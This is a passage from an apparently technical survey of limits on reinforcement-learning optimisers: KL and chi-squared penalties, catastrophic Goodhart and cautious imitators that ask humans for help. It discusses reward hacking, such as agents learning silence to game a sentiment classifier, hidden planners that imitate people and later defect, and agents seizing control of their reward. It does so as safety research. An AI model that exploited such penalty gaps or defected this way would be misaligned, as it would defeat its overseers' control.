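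All these figures are worst cases, in which the dangerous actions earn the most reward and training finds them, which it may not. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) adjusted the weights of small language models to make chosen rare outputs common, in order to estimate the outputs' original probabilities. They point out that a model learns almost nothing from a signal that registers only the event itself, because nearly every sample misses it. They succeeded with events as rare as one in a billion by using a signal that also rewards progress towards the event. A reward for restoring service quickly could work the same way, since it favours many small shortcuts on the way to the dangerous one.

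### Acts that people never commit

The discussion so far has assumed that the base model's probabilities are correct. If administrators delete the wrong database once in a million commands, an accurate model of them does so at the same rate, and a KL budget allows the system to do it much more often. More training data would only make the model's estimate of this error rate more precise.

A model may also give some probability to acts that no demonstrator would commit, because its training data is too limited to rule them out. Suppose administrators never email the company's passwords to a stranger, but the model gives this a probability of one in 1,000. The divergence from the administrators to the model is only about 0.001 nats, so training barely corrects the error. A system that copies the model exactly has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the administrators.

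Ordinary distances don't behave like this, because they obey the triangle inequality. If one town is a mile from a second, and the second is a mile from a third, the first and third are at most two miles apart. KL divergence has no such limit. In *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen and colleagues use a similar example to show that a system can be infinitely far from people even when both are close to the same model.

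If designers could measure a system's divergence from the people themselves, rather than from a model of them, any finite limit on that divergence would rule out acts that people never commit. The system could still make human errors more often than people do. A real system has both problems, and better imitation helps only with the acts that people never commit.

### Why more data may not help

Cohen and colleagues prove that, at least in new situations, the probability that an ideal imitator commits these acts need not shrink towards zero as its training data grows.

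Their imitator is Bayesian. It considers every computer program that could have produced the human record and weights each by how well it predicted the record and how short it is. Each extra bit of length halves a program's initial weight. The imitator predicts the next action by taking the weighted average of all the programs' predictions, which no real computer can calculate in full.

Take any program that predicts people well, and add an instruction: once some event *E* happens, stop imitating people and pursue the goal *U* as effectively as possible. If *E* has never happened, the original program and the altered one have made identical predictions, so no amount of past data can distinguish them. The altered program has less weight only because it is longer, by

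$$\Delta = K(U) + K(E) + K(\text{target}) + d \ \text{ bits}$$

*K* is the length of the shortest program that specifies something. The target is a number that tells the search when a plan is good enough, and *d* is a constant for the search code itself. The altered programs together hold at least a fraction 2^(−Δ) of the imitator's total weight. When *E* happens, the imitator therefore gives every action sequence at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the goal-seeking policy gives it. A system that switches to that policy pays at most Δ ln 2 nats, however long it then continues. (The paper divides by log 2 instead of multiplying, which gives a looser bound that is still valid.)

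This is the paper's first theorem. If Δ were 20 bits, the switch would add at most 14 nats to the agent's distance from the human-like model, the same as making a one-in-a-million event certain. Real search code would surely need more. At 1,000 bits the switch would add up to 693 nats. An agent with an allowance of 0.01 nats per token would accumulate that much in 69,300 tokens, or about nine days if it typed 200 commands a day at 40 tokens each. Imitating people uses none of the allowance, so the agent can do that while it waits for *E* and save the whole allowance for afterwards.

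The amount of training data does not appear in the bound. More data only means that the simplest events have already happened, so *E* has to be more complicated to be new. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to happen grows, in the long run, more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Their proof uses the number of the time step, because reaching a round number for the first time is new and easy to describe. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

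The theorem shows that a high-reward policy incurs only a small penalty, but concluding that the policy is dangerous requires further assumptions. Cohen and colleagues consider an agent that could secure maximum reward permanently only by seizing control of how people reward it, and that is capable enough to recognise this. The result is compatible with Cohen and Hutter's view that imitators are probably safe. An imitator that only samples from its own probabilities would rarely pick the goal-seeking policy, whereas an optimiser searches for it.

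A commenter on the LessWrong post by Cohen and colleagues suggested penalising strangeness at several scales, so that the text has to look normal both token by token and in summary. If a system had switched to an alien plan, each token might look ordinary while a summary of the text looked very odd. The commenter thought someone would have to test whether low probability and oddness go together in summaries.

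### Total variation distance is worse

Cohen and colleagues also considered replacing KL divergence with total variation distance, which measures how much probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. If designers let the system move 5% of the probability, it earns the most reward by taking that 5% from the worst-scoring actions and giving it all to the best-scoring one. That action's probability can rise from zero to 5%, even if the base model perfectly copies a trustworthy person.

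According to the paper's second theorem, only actions that are optimal for the reward become more likely under such a limit. Designers want to avoid this when the danger is extreme reward-seeking. KL divergence at least keeps an action's probability at zero if it is zero under the human-like model, because raising it would make the divergence infinite.

### The silent teacher

To see whether a real model behaves like the ideal imitator, Cohen and colleagues set up conversations between a teacher and a student. The base version of Mixtral-8x7B, a language model trained only to predict text, wrote the student's lines. The agent they trained, which used the same model as its base, wrote the teacher's lines. After each student reply, a sentiment classifier rated how positive the reply was from 0 to 1, and the agent received that rating as its reward. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens.

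They first tried the usual fixed penalty per token but could not find a good setting. Once the agent discovered a high-reward strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty, and with a higher penalty the agent never learned anything. So they built the agent so that it had to stay within a total budget for each conversation. They trained three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with 10, and discarded one of the 10-nat agents because it had learned to get much less reward than the others.

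The agents with 20 nats learned to say nothing. The student then tended to say nothing as well, and the classifier scored an empty reply as neutral, at 0.5. The agents used much of their budget on the first few empty turns. After that, Mixtral also gave silence a high probability, so staying silent used very little more. They also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies, and so more rewards, into the conversation. The agents with 10 nats could not do all of this within their budget, but they used nearly all of it to move towards silence.

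GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of conversations. The first number in each pair below is the share that the first-named agent won.

| Comparison | "Better" | "More complex/unpredictable" |
|---|---|---|
| 10 nats against base model | 15% to 85% | 29% to 71% |
| 20 nats against base model | 11% to 89% | 4% to 96% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 18% to 82% | 14% to 86% |

Doubling the length of the conversations without changing the budget halved the divergence per token. Empty replies stayed about as frequent with a budget of 10 nats and became more frequent with 20. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should think about total divergence instead of divergence per token.

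They also argue that the agents had moved further from people than from Mixtral. An agent that is always silent can be within 10 nats of human teachers only if the teacher is silent in at least one human conversation in 22,000, which they find implausible. The argument is weaker for an agent that is silent only some of the time. By the budget formula, an agent that is silent in half of its conversations could stay within 10 nats even if human teachers were silent in only one conversation in two billion.

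Cohen and colleagues call the result bad but not catastrophic. They say it doesn't directly validate the theorem, because both Mixtral and the training were too weak. The theorem also concerns an unrealistic learning algorithm. In their view, the experiment confirms that a base model assigns some probability to simple, unhuman behaviour and that an optimiser can exploit this with little penalty, but not that the highest-reward plans are simple. Silence is simple, but not because it earns a high reward. They propose keeping the agent close to a more cautious imitator that asks for help when it is unsure, though nobody yet knows how to build such an imitator efficiently.

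### Rewards with extreme errors

A KL limit can fail even when the base model is perfect, if the reward is occasionally wrong by a huge amount. Kwa and colleagues write the reward as the true value of an action plus an error. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. They prove that if the base model's rewards are heavy-tailed, some policies can earn arbitrarily high average reward with arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base model.

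Suppose the chance of a reward above *t* is 1/*t*² under the base model. A system can gain 10 points on average by aiming for rewards above 1,000 and getting them 1% of the time. The base model gets them once in a million times, so the system's divergence from it is 0.08 nats. If the system instead aims for rewards above a million and gets them once in 100,000 times, it gains the same 10 points with a divergence of only 0.00015 nats. With an exponential tail, where the chance is *e*^(−*t*), the divergence approaches 10 nats as *t* rises, so there is nothing to gain from aiming higher.

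If these extreme rewards are errors, the system's measured reward rises sharply but its real usefulness does not change. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Selecting only from actions above a high threshold has the same problem under slightly stronger assumptions, so a very strict quantilizer would not become more useful either, though its cap on hidden harm would still hold.

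If the errors have light tails and are independent of the true value, weakening the penalty can make the system more and more useful. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that the errors are probably not independent of the true value in practice.

Kwa and colleagues also tested two reward models, which are networks trained to predict which answers people prefer. Ratings of ordinary generated text looked light-tailed, though one test on random tokens was ambiguous. They then searched for token sequences that one model overrated. The best sequence they found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add 13 nats of distance from the original model and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. The penalty would have worked well there. But future rewards may have heavier tails, so they recommend bounded or light-tailed rewards as a precaution.

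### Stronger penalties

One remedy is a divergence that reacts more strongly to large increases. The chi-squared divergence averages the probability ratio itself instead of its logarithm:

$$\chi^2(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)} - 1$$

Raising a dangerous action from one in a million to 1% costs 0.08 nats of KL divergence, but a chi-squared divergence of about 100.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, prove a guarantee for this penalty. Let *r* be the correlation between the proxy reward and the true reward under the base policy, and measure gains over that policy in standard deviations. Then

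$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

With a correlation of 0.9 and a chi-squared divergence of 1, a proxy gain above 0.44 standard deviations guarantees some true improvement. With a divergence of 100, the gain has to exceed 4.4 standard deviations.

The theorem compares how often the two policies visit each state and take each action there, not just which actions they choose in a given state. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the base policy's actions but led to very different blood sugar levels. Limiting the divergence between the policies' actions gave no improvement over the base policy in this task, but limiting the divergence in how often they visited each state and took each action there cut the loss by about a third, with either KL or chi-squared divergence.

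The choice between KL and chi-squared made less difference. When Laidlaw and colleagues trained a language model on a learned reward, the median true reward was 16.94 with the chi-squared penalty and 16.81 with KL. The base policy scored 16.37, and training without any penalty lowered it to 9.16. In a pandemic simulation, the best KL penalty beat the best chi-squared one.

In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) reach a similar conclusion for models trained on a fixed set of human preferences. They prove that a KL penalty is too weak to stop a model from overfitting to errors in the learned reward. Their alternative, a chi-squared penalty, needs a one-line change to a common training method.

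Both measures belong to a family called Rényi divergences, with an order α that sets how heavily large ratios count:

$$D_\alpha(P \,\|\, Q) = \frac{1}{\alpha-1}\,\ln\sum_x P(x)^\alpha\,Q(x)^{1-\alpha}$$

As α approaches 1, this becomes the KL divergence. At order 2 it is ln(1 + χ²), and at infinite order it is the logarithm of the largest ratio, so limiting it is the same as capping every action. Keeping only the dangerous actions in the sum shows that a budget of *b* nats can raise their probability to at most

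$$x \le (p\,e^b)^{\,1-1/\alpha}$$

When *p* is one in a million and the budget is 10 nats, the limit is 76% for KL, 15% at order 2, 3.2% at order 10 and 2.2% at infinite order. Most of the reduction therefore comes from moving from KL to order 2.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, prove that for orders above 1 a fixed budget limits how far the average reward can rise, even for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards. They trained a small language model on rewards raised to powers as high as ten, which made the extremes far more influential, and scored the results with a stronger reward model not used in training. This score rose and then collapsed under a KL penalty, but generally rose and levelled off under penalties of order 2 to 10. They used the same β throughout, and a higher order never gives a smaller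 divergence, so part of the benefit may have come from a heavier penalty.

Designers don't always want a cap on every action. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) keeps a model close to a safer one to reduce copyright risk, and mainly uses KL divergence because infringement depends on the similarity of whole passages, not on one likely token. A cap on each action matters more for an agent with access to a database, because a single command can do all the damage.

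All these penalties allow good habits to disappear. *ARMOR* (2026) points out that KL divergence in this direction penalises a system for doing things the base model seldom does, but hardly for neglecting things the base model often does. If one administrator in ten checks the server's name before a deletion, dropping the habit adds about 0.1 nats to the system's penalty, or 0.7 if half of them check.

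### How far developers still use KL penalties

Training recipes published since 2024 differ in whether they include a KL penalty, particularly for models trained on mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers.

Many of these recipes start from GRPO, a method that samples several answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Standard GRPO includes a KL penalty, as does the version for DeepSeek-R1 described in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). DAPO, a popular variant, drops the penalty, as *BFS-PO* (2026) notes. *Magistral* (2025), which describes a reasoning model from the company Mistral, also removes it, explaining that the model moved far from its starting point anyway and that keeping a second copy to measure the distance was not worth the extra computation. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) drops it because two models did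 not fit in the memory of the two processors available.

Other developers keep the penalty, mostly to stop training from breaking down:

| Source | Result |
|---|---|
| *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) | Without the penalty, GRPO collapsed when rewards were sparse |
| *PrAg-PO* (2026) | A strong penalty delayed collapse but gave much lower accuracy than the paper's own method |
| *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025) | Average accuracy was 53.4% with the penalty and 54.0% without |

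The penalty is still standard in training on human preferences. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) reports that most practical implementations use it. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) finds that it works decently, though the paper's own method works better when the reward model is weak. These training recipes are mostly for small or openly documented models, so they don't establish what the leading companies do.

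Even where developers keep the penalty, it may do little to prevent rare dangerous actions. With a common setting of β = 0.04, if rewards run from 0 to 1 and training finds the best policy, an action can become up to *e*²⁵ (about 70 billion) times as likely as it was under the human-like model. This figure is only a rough guide, because GRPO rescales rewards and averages the penalty over tokens.

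The reference model often isn't a model of people either. Developers may have already trained it further, and some replace it as training proceeds. The recipe in *Scaling Up RL* (2025) resets the reference periodically, which helps training continue for longer. But each reset also starts a new budget for distance from the reference. With 1 nat per stage, the probability of a one-in-a-million event can rise to 9.5% in the first stage, 68% in the second and 100% in the third. A single budget of 3 nats would have allowed it to reach only 26%.

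Recipes without a penalty still have clipping, which removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set factor in one update. Clipping compares the model with its own recent version, not with the base model, so changes can compound over many updates. Some of these recipes use an upper factor of 1.28, at which a token can become a million times as likely in 56 updates.

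## Imitators that ask for help when uncertain

A model of human behaviour may give some probability to acts that people never commit, because its training data doesn't rule them out, and an optimiser can exploit this. To address this, Cohen and colleagues described an imitator in 2022 that compares several plausible models of the human demonstrator, acts by itself only to the extent that the models agree, and otherwise asks the demonstrator to choose.

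### How the imitator chooses

The imitator starts with a list of candidate models of the demonstrator, each with a prior weight for how plausible it is. Whenever the demonstrator acts, the imitator multiplies each model's weight by the probability the model gave to that action, then rescales the weights so they sum to 1. It learns nothing about the demonstrator from its own actions.

Before each action, the imitator ranks the models by weight. Its top set contains each model whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that model and all the models ranked above it. With α = 0.001 and three models weighing 90%, 9.95% and 0.05%, the top set contains only the first two.

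The imitator takes each available action with the lowest probability that any model in the top set assigns to it. These minimums usually add up to less than 1. The remainder is the query probability, the chance that the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose.

Suppose an administrator's standby database has stopped copying from the primary, and two models of the administrator are left in the top set.

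| Action | Model A | Model B | Imitator acts by itself | Total if Model A is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty the standby and copy again | 70% | 50% | 50% | 64.07% |
| Run a one-line repair | 29.9% | 50% | 29.9% | 35.91% |
| Empty the primary | 0.1% | 0% | 0% | 0.02% |
| Ask the administrator | – | – | 20.1% | – |

The last column includes what the administrator does when asked. The administrator working alone would empty the primary by mistake once in 1,000 times. With the imitator in charge, this happens about once in 5,000 times, because the imitator never does it by itself.

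Cohen and colleagues simulated the travel agent who picks restaurants by intuition. She has three clients and chooses four yes-or-no features for each restaurant, such as whether it has a Michelin star. For each client and feature, the probability of a yes is 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so there are 3¹² = 531,441 possible models of her. A client quits if the recommendations fit some other set of probabilities more than 100 times better than the client's own.

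In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, with α set to 10⁻¹⁴, the imitator asked the agent about 487 times per run and no client quit. Clients want a recommendation in three-eighths of the steps, or about 12,300 times per run, so the agent had to answer only about 4% of the requests. The imitator was still cautious 1,000 steps into one run. The most likely model assigned a 22% probability to one combination of features, but the imitator used 11%, the lowest probability assigned by any model in the top set.

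### What the theorems guarantee

Let *w* be the prior weight of the true model of the demonstrator, |*A*| the number of available actions, and θ_*t* the query probability at step *t*. The first theorem limits how much the imitator asks:

$$E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\theta_t^3\right] \le s, \quad\text{where}\quad s = \frac{|A|}{\alpha^3}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right)$$

An infinite sum of this kind can be finite only if the query probability shrinks towards zero, but the imitator may never stop asking. For example, a query probability of *t*^(−0.4) satisfies the theorem and falls to 0.4% after a million steps, yet the total number of queries still grows without limit.

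By the second theorem, the true model stays in the top set forever with probability at least 1 − α/*w*, because the inverse of its weight never rises on average when the demonstrator follows that model. If the true model's starting weight *w* is 0.1 and α is 0.001, the inverse starts at 10. The model can leave the top set only if its weight falls below α, which would put the inverse above 1,000. A positive quantity that doesn't rise on average has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100 times its starting value.

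By the third theorem, the imitator's own action probabilities converge to the demonstrator's as long as the true model stays in the top set. By the fourth, the KL divergence from the demonstrator over *t* steps grows no faster than *t*^(2/3), so the divergence per step approaches zero.

Theorem 5 is about dangerous events. Suppose an event would have probability *P* over *t* steps if the demonstrator acted the whole time. With the imitator in charge, the probability that the event happens and the true model stays in the top set is at most

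$$\frac{t^2 s}{\left(\ln\dfrac{t^2 s}{27P} \;-\; 3\ln\ln\left(1+\dfrac{(t^2 s)^{1/3}}{3P^{1/3}}\right)\right)^3}$$

As *P* approaches zero, so does this limit, though very slowly.

The theorems assume realizability, meaning that one of the candidate models matches the demonstrator exactly. The list of candidates can be infinite and could consist of, for example, all programs that meet a speed limit, but Cohen and colleagues concede that no computer model will match a real person exactly. The fourth and fifth theorems also assume fairness, meaning that neither the environment nor the demonstrator reacts to who chose the earlier actions. None of the theorems assumes that the demonstrator is competent or careful, or that anyone can reset the environment after a disaster.

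*Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a post announcing the work, recommends the method as a defense against hidden planners, which imitate people well during training and later pursue their own goals. A planner predicts the demonstrator as well as the true model does until it defects, so both can be in the top set. When it defects, the two models' predictions differ, and the imitator gives the planner's action no more probability than the true model does. The imitator then probably asks the demonstrator, whose answer counts against the planner. But if many planners defect at different times, the imitator may have to ask about each one.

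### A limit of two for each action

The proof of Theorem 5 starts from a simpler fact that is more useful for human error rates. While the true model is in the top set, the imitator's own probability for an action can't exceed the demonstrator's, because it is a minimum over models that include the true one. The imitator also asks with probability θ, and the demonstrator then takes the action at the usual rate. Adding the two gives

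$$\pi_{\text{imitator}}(a) \;\le\; (1+\theta)\,\pi_{\text{demonstrator}}(a) \;\le\; 2\,\pi_{\text{demonstrator}}(a)$$

The amplification factor for a single action is therefore at most 2, and it falls towards 1 as the imitator asks less often. The one-line repair in the table reaches the limit exactly, since 35.91% is 1.201 times 29.9%.

These limits can be added up over a long task. Suppose the demonstrator would take a dangerous action with probability at most *p* in every situation the imitator reaches. If the imitator asks for help *Q* times on average in *N* steps, the expected number of dangerous actions is at most (*N* + *Q*)*p*. At the travel agency's rate of 487 queries in 32,768 steps, this limit is only 1.5% more than *Np*.

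The probability of harm from a combination of actions can grow much faster, because the factors multiply along a sequence. If the query probability is 50% at each of ten steps, a particular sequence of ten actions can become 1.5¹⁰ (about 58) times as likely. Theorem 5 has to cover such sequences.

### Theorem 5 with numbers

The following calculation is not from the paper but puts invented values into its formula. Suppose there are two available actions, the true model has a prior weight of 0.1, α is 0.001, and the task has 1,000 steps. Then

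$$s = \frac{2}{0.001^3}\left(\frac{24}{0.1}+12\right) = 5.04\times10^{11}, \qquad t^2 s = 5.04\times10^{17}$$

The table shows the highest probability that Theorem 5 then allows for various events.

| Probability if the demonstrator acts | Theorem 5's limit for the imitator |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 11 trillion |
| 1 in 1 million | 6.4 trillion |
| 3 in 1 trillion | 3.1 trillion |
| 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 31 billion |
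| *e*^(−795,811) | 1 |

A limit above 1 says nothing. To find where the limit becomes useful, we can use the slightly tighter form of the theorem that appears in its proof. That form falls below 1 exactly when

$$P < e^{-(t^2 s)^{1/3}} \approx e^{-795{,}811}$$

This threshold is about one in 10^345,616. Reliability engineers seldom accept an estimate below one in 100,000 for a human error, so no measured error rate is nearly low enough to make the theorem informative. Even for a one-step task, the threshold is about *e*^(−7,958), although the simple argument above shows that one step can at most double any probability.

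With these values, the second theorem allows up to a 1% chance that the imitator drops the true model at some point, after which none of the limits apply. Reducing that chance to one in a million requires an α of 10⁻⁷, which lowers the threshold for Theorem 5 to about *e*^(−8 billion).

The theorem is so weak partly because it covers every possible event, including events that happen only when the imitator asks far more than usual. The constants in the proof are also very large. If all the models in the travel agency simulation start with equal weight, the first theorem caps the sum of cubed query probabilities at about 2 × 10⁵⁰. The actual sum can't have been much above 487, because cubing a probability never increases it and the uncubed probabilities add up to the expected number of queries. Cohen and colleagues call the dependence on α "unfortunate" and don't know whether a better proof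 could improve it.

### Keeping an optimiser close to a cautious imitator

In 2024, Cohen and colleagues suggested using this imitator as the base distribution for reinforcement learning. They call it a pessimistic imitator because it assigns each action the lowest plausible probability. An ordinary KL limit can fail because a system that stays close to a model of people may still behave very differently from the people themselves.

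The paper's Theorem 3 restates the earlier result that the true model probably stays in the top set. Theorem 4 shows that, as long as the true model is in that set, any system within a KL budget *b* of the pessimistic imitator is also within *b* of the demonstrator. This is because the pessimistic imitator's probabilities are never higher than the demonstrator's, and lowering the base probabilities cannot reduce the divergence. If people never take an action, the pessimistic imitator gives it a probability of zero, and a system that takes it has an infinite divergence from the imitator.

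Sometimes the models disagree so much that no system can act without exceeding its budget. The system must then be able to decline to act and, if someone is available, ask for help. Cohen and colleagues suggest scoring an interrupted task as zero, so that the system acts whenever its budget allows. They expect such a system to be moderately superhuman at best and acknowledge that a continuing need for human oversight may be a significant drawback.

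They write that the method could prevent superhuman planners from doing some act X if the demonstrators "never attempt to do X". The word "attempt" makes this condition stricter, because a demonstrator who tries to break into a bank's computers and fails has still violated it, and a more capable system might succeed.

### If people do it once in a million times

Theorem 4 offers much less protection against acts that people do commit. Even when the budget is measured from the administrators' own behavior, 10 nats is enough to raise the probability of a deletion from one in a million to 76%.

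The same inequality would strengthen a quantilizer's guarantee. If the quantilizer uses the pessimistic imitator as its base, its cap of 1/*q* holds relative to the real demonstrator, not just relative to a model that may overestimate rare actions.

The pessimistic imitator can also make fewer errors than its demonstrators. Suppose a log contains 1,000 deletions by an administrator, one of which hit the wrong database. Three models start with equal weight and differ only in the probability they assign to this slip, which is one in 100, one in 1,000 or one in a million per deletion. With α = 0.001, all three remain in the top set after this log. The imitator therefore makes the slip by itself in one in a million deletions and asks the administrator for help in about 1%. If the administrator's true error rate is one in 1,000, slips in the administrator's answers bring the total to about 11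 in a million, roughly a ninetieth of the human rate.

This protection ends when the imitator learns more about its demonstrators. If the demonstrator slips a second time, the most optimistic model becomes another 1,000 times less plausible relative to the true one, so the imitator drops it and makes the slip once in 1,000 times, as people do. After 100 slips in 100,000 deletions, the top set can't include any model whose slip rate is below about two-thirds of the observed rate. The imitator therefore avoids many errors that it has rarely or never seen, but copies common ones. Routine violations are the worst case because all plausible models predict that people will commit them, so the imitator doesn't ask for help.

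### The human who answers

The imitator asks for help when its models disagree, which happens most in unfamiliar situations. The error databases that He and Söffker compared suggest that people are also most likely to err in those situations. Suppose a person errs once in 1,000 routine decisions and once in ten unfamiliar ones, and the imitator asks about the unfamiliar 1%. Routine decisions and the person's answers then each contribute about one error per 1,000 total decisions, so about half of all errors come from the safeguard of asking for help.

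The person would have faced the same difficult decisions without the imitator, so this doesn't contradict the theorems. But the fairness assumption also requires the person to answer as well as if they had done the earlier work themselves. An administrator who has typed every command that evening knows what state the servers are in, while one who is interrupted by a query during other work has to reconstruct it from a log, perhaps in a hurry. In the experiment by Altmann and colleagues described earlier, people lost their place in a sequence of steps up to seven times as often after an interruption.

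If being summoned makes the administrator ten times as likely to do something dangerous, the total probability is at most *p* + 10θ*p*, where *p* is the usual rate and θ is the fraction of the time the imitator asks. This bound is 1.4*p* if the imitator asks 4% of the time, but 11*p* at the start, when it asks about everything. The imitator learns only from actions the administrator chose, so if most of these are answers to queries, it will copy the habits of an interrupted administrator.

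Grouping the queries may help. The 2022 paper by Cohen and colleagues mentions a method by Hoque and colleagues in which the imitator starts asking when its estimated error exceeds one threshold and continues until the error falls below a lower one. The human answers more queries in total but is interrupted less often.

### Asking a mentor to avoid catastrophe

In later work, the agent asks for help when a situation is unlike those it has asked about before, instead of when its models disagree. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) call the person who answers a mentor. At each step, the agent has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm. The product of these chances is its chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout the task. The agent's regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout the task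 minus its own.

They assume local generalization, which means that what the mentor does in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. Their first result is that, even so, an agent that asks in a shrinking share of steps will almost certainly cause a catastrophe in some environments where the mentor never would. To construct such an environment, they divide the possible situations into many small groups, so that knowing the safe action in one group reveals nothing about the others. The agent never asks about most of the groups, so it has to guess and is often wrong. Each wrong guess adds a little risk, and over enough steps a catastrophe becomes nearly certain.

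If the mentor's policy also comes from a known class that is simple enough to learn in a setting without catastrophes, the agent's regret and its rate of asking for help can both approach zero as the task gets longer. The agent follows a learned policy, but asks for help when the mentor hasn't shown it the action that policy proposes in any similar situation.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this to agents that also have to earn reward. Many earlier guarantees compare the agent with a good policy only in the situations the agent has reached, so an agent that has crashed its car can still meet them by doing as well as possible with a crashed car. In this paper, the agent and the mentor start from the same place, and the agent has to earn nearly as much reward as the mentor over the whole task.

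They say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It needs a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has. It also needs many queries. When situations have *n* features, the number of queries over *T* steps grows as *T*^((2*n*+1)/(2*n*+2)), which is almost as fast as *T* when *n* is large. For ten features and a million steps, this is about 530,000 queries, before multiplying by constants that depend on the problem.

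In both papers, the mentor can be far from perfect but always takes the same action in the same situation. An administrator who acts on the wrong server on one of 1,000 identical nights doesn't fit this assumption. The 2022 imitator does allow for such randomness. A slip could also do lasting damage, because the agent treats the mentor's answer as evidence that the action is safe in similar situations. After one wrong answer, it may take the wrong action in those situations without asking.

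The agent's safety also depends on the mentor's. A mentor who causes a catastrophe once in a million steps will almost certainly cause one within ten million, and an agent with zero regret would do no better. Plaut and colleagues (2024) therefore say that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is "almost always safe", and that it may be better to avoid an application if no such mentor exists.

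Other methods make different assumptions about the human. Plaut and colleagues (2025) explain that Kosoy's 2019 method lets the agent outperform its mentor in the long run, but only if the mentor always acts safely and sometimes takes the best action. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) allows imperfect demonstrations. Its learner tries to infer what the human wants and asks for the most informative demonstrations. It assumes that people act approximately optimally for their goals, which is reasonable if their mistakes are occasional, but it might mistake a shortcut that everyone takes for something people want.

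### Disagreement among neural networks

No real computer can keep track of every plausible program, so a practical system needs a substitute for the top set. One candidate is an ensemble, a group of neural networks trained on the same demonstrations. *EnsembleDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2018) measures doubt by the variance of the networks' outputs. During training, the imitator acts only if the variance is low and the networks' average action is close to the expert's. Otherwise the expert acts.

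Menda and colleagues assume that experts avoid dangerous states, which would make an unfamiliar state more likely to be near danger. In one of their tests, ten networks learned to balance an inverted pendulum. The expert was a mathematical control law that made no random errors, so the test provides no evidence about human slips.

They also assume that the expert usually has one preferred action. Suppose half of all drivers steer left around an obstacle and half steer right. A network trained to minimise squared error will predict the average, which is straight ahead. All ten networks may agree on this, so the measured doubt is low. Comparing the networks' average prediction with the expert's action would reveal the problem, but only while an expert is present.

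Cohen and colleagues think an ensemble may be a step towards a practical pessimistic imitator. They are reluctant to recommend using an ensemble where catastrophes are possible, unless there is a strong argument that it covers all the relevant possibilities. Networks in an ensemble that share the same design and data may well make the same mistake. Even a perfect ensemble would measure only uncertainty about what the expert will do, and that uncertainty can be low when the expert is predictably wrong.

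Some methods measure success by how closely the robot agrees with the expert. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) has a robot ask for help in the states where its action would differ most from the expert's. After about 5,000 steps, the robot did as well as one trained with a method that needs a human to watch continuously. However, measuring success by agreement counts it as an error when the robot avoids a mistake the expert would make.

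### Execution guarantees for robots

Ahmed, Akash and Begum (2026), in *To Do or Not to Do*, propose an "execution guarantee" for robots that doesn't require a human on call. They start with a policy that has learned a task from camera images and find the region where it works reliably. From any position in that region, the robot must be able to see its goal, and its view must resemble those in the demonstrations. A recovery controller then changes the robot's movements as little as possible to keep it inside the region. While the robot stays there, the policy is guaranteed to achieve its own highest success rate.

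They tested this on a robot arm that sorted sweets into a bin. When no other sweets were in the way, one policy's success rate rose from 55–62% to 85–87%, though the arm still failed about one time in seven. In a simulated lifting task, the same policy's success rate rose from 91–93% to 100%.

Ahmed and colleagues assume that the demonstrations cover the relevant views of the goal, but they do not assume that the demonstrators performed the task safely. They note that safety depends on context, since a spilled jar of liquid is a serious hazard in an older person's home but may matter less in a factory. If the demonstrators often spill some liquid and the policy copies them, the recovery controller will keep the robot where it can copy them most reliably.

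## Making demonstrations safer

An imitator that asks for help is only about as safe as the people who answer, so designers also want to lower *p*, the chance that a demonstrated action is dangerous. They can have a second person check each command, remove errors from the data, work out from people's behaviour which actions are dangerous, or block those actions while the system runs. Each method requires a person or system to recognise the error, and the conditions that cause an error often also hide it.

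### A second pair of eyes

Suppose an administrator types a wrong command once in 1,000 times, and a colleague who must approve every command misses a wrong one once in 1,000 times. If the two fail independently, one command in a million is wrong and gets through. *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980) sets out a method called THERP, which requires analysts to justify assuming independence between steps within a task. THERP has five levels of dependence, the degree to which one failure makes a second more likely. SPAR-H uses the same levels, and the worksheets in Kelly and Boring's course give the formulas, where *N* is the checker's failure probability without dependence.

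| Dependence | Checker's failure probability after an error | With *N* = 0.001 | Wrong commands that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | *N* | 0.001 | 0.000001 |
| Low | (1 + 19*N*)/20 | 0.051 | 0.00005 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*N*)/7 | 0.144 | 0.00014 |
| High | (1 + *N*)/2 | 0.50 | 0.0005 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0.001 |

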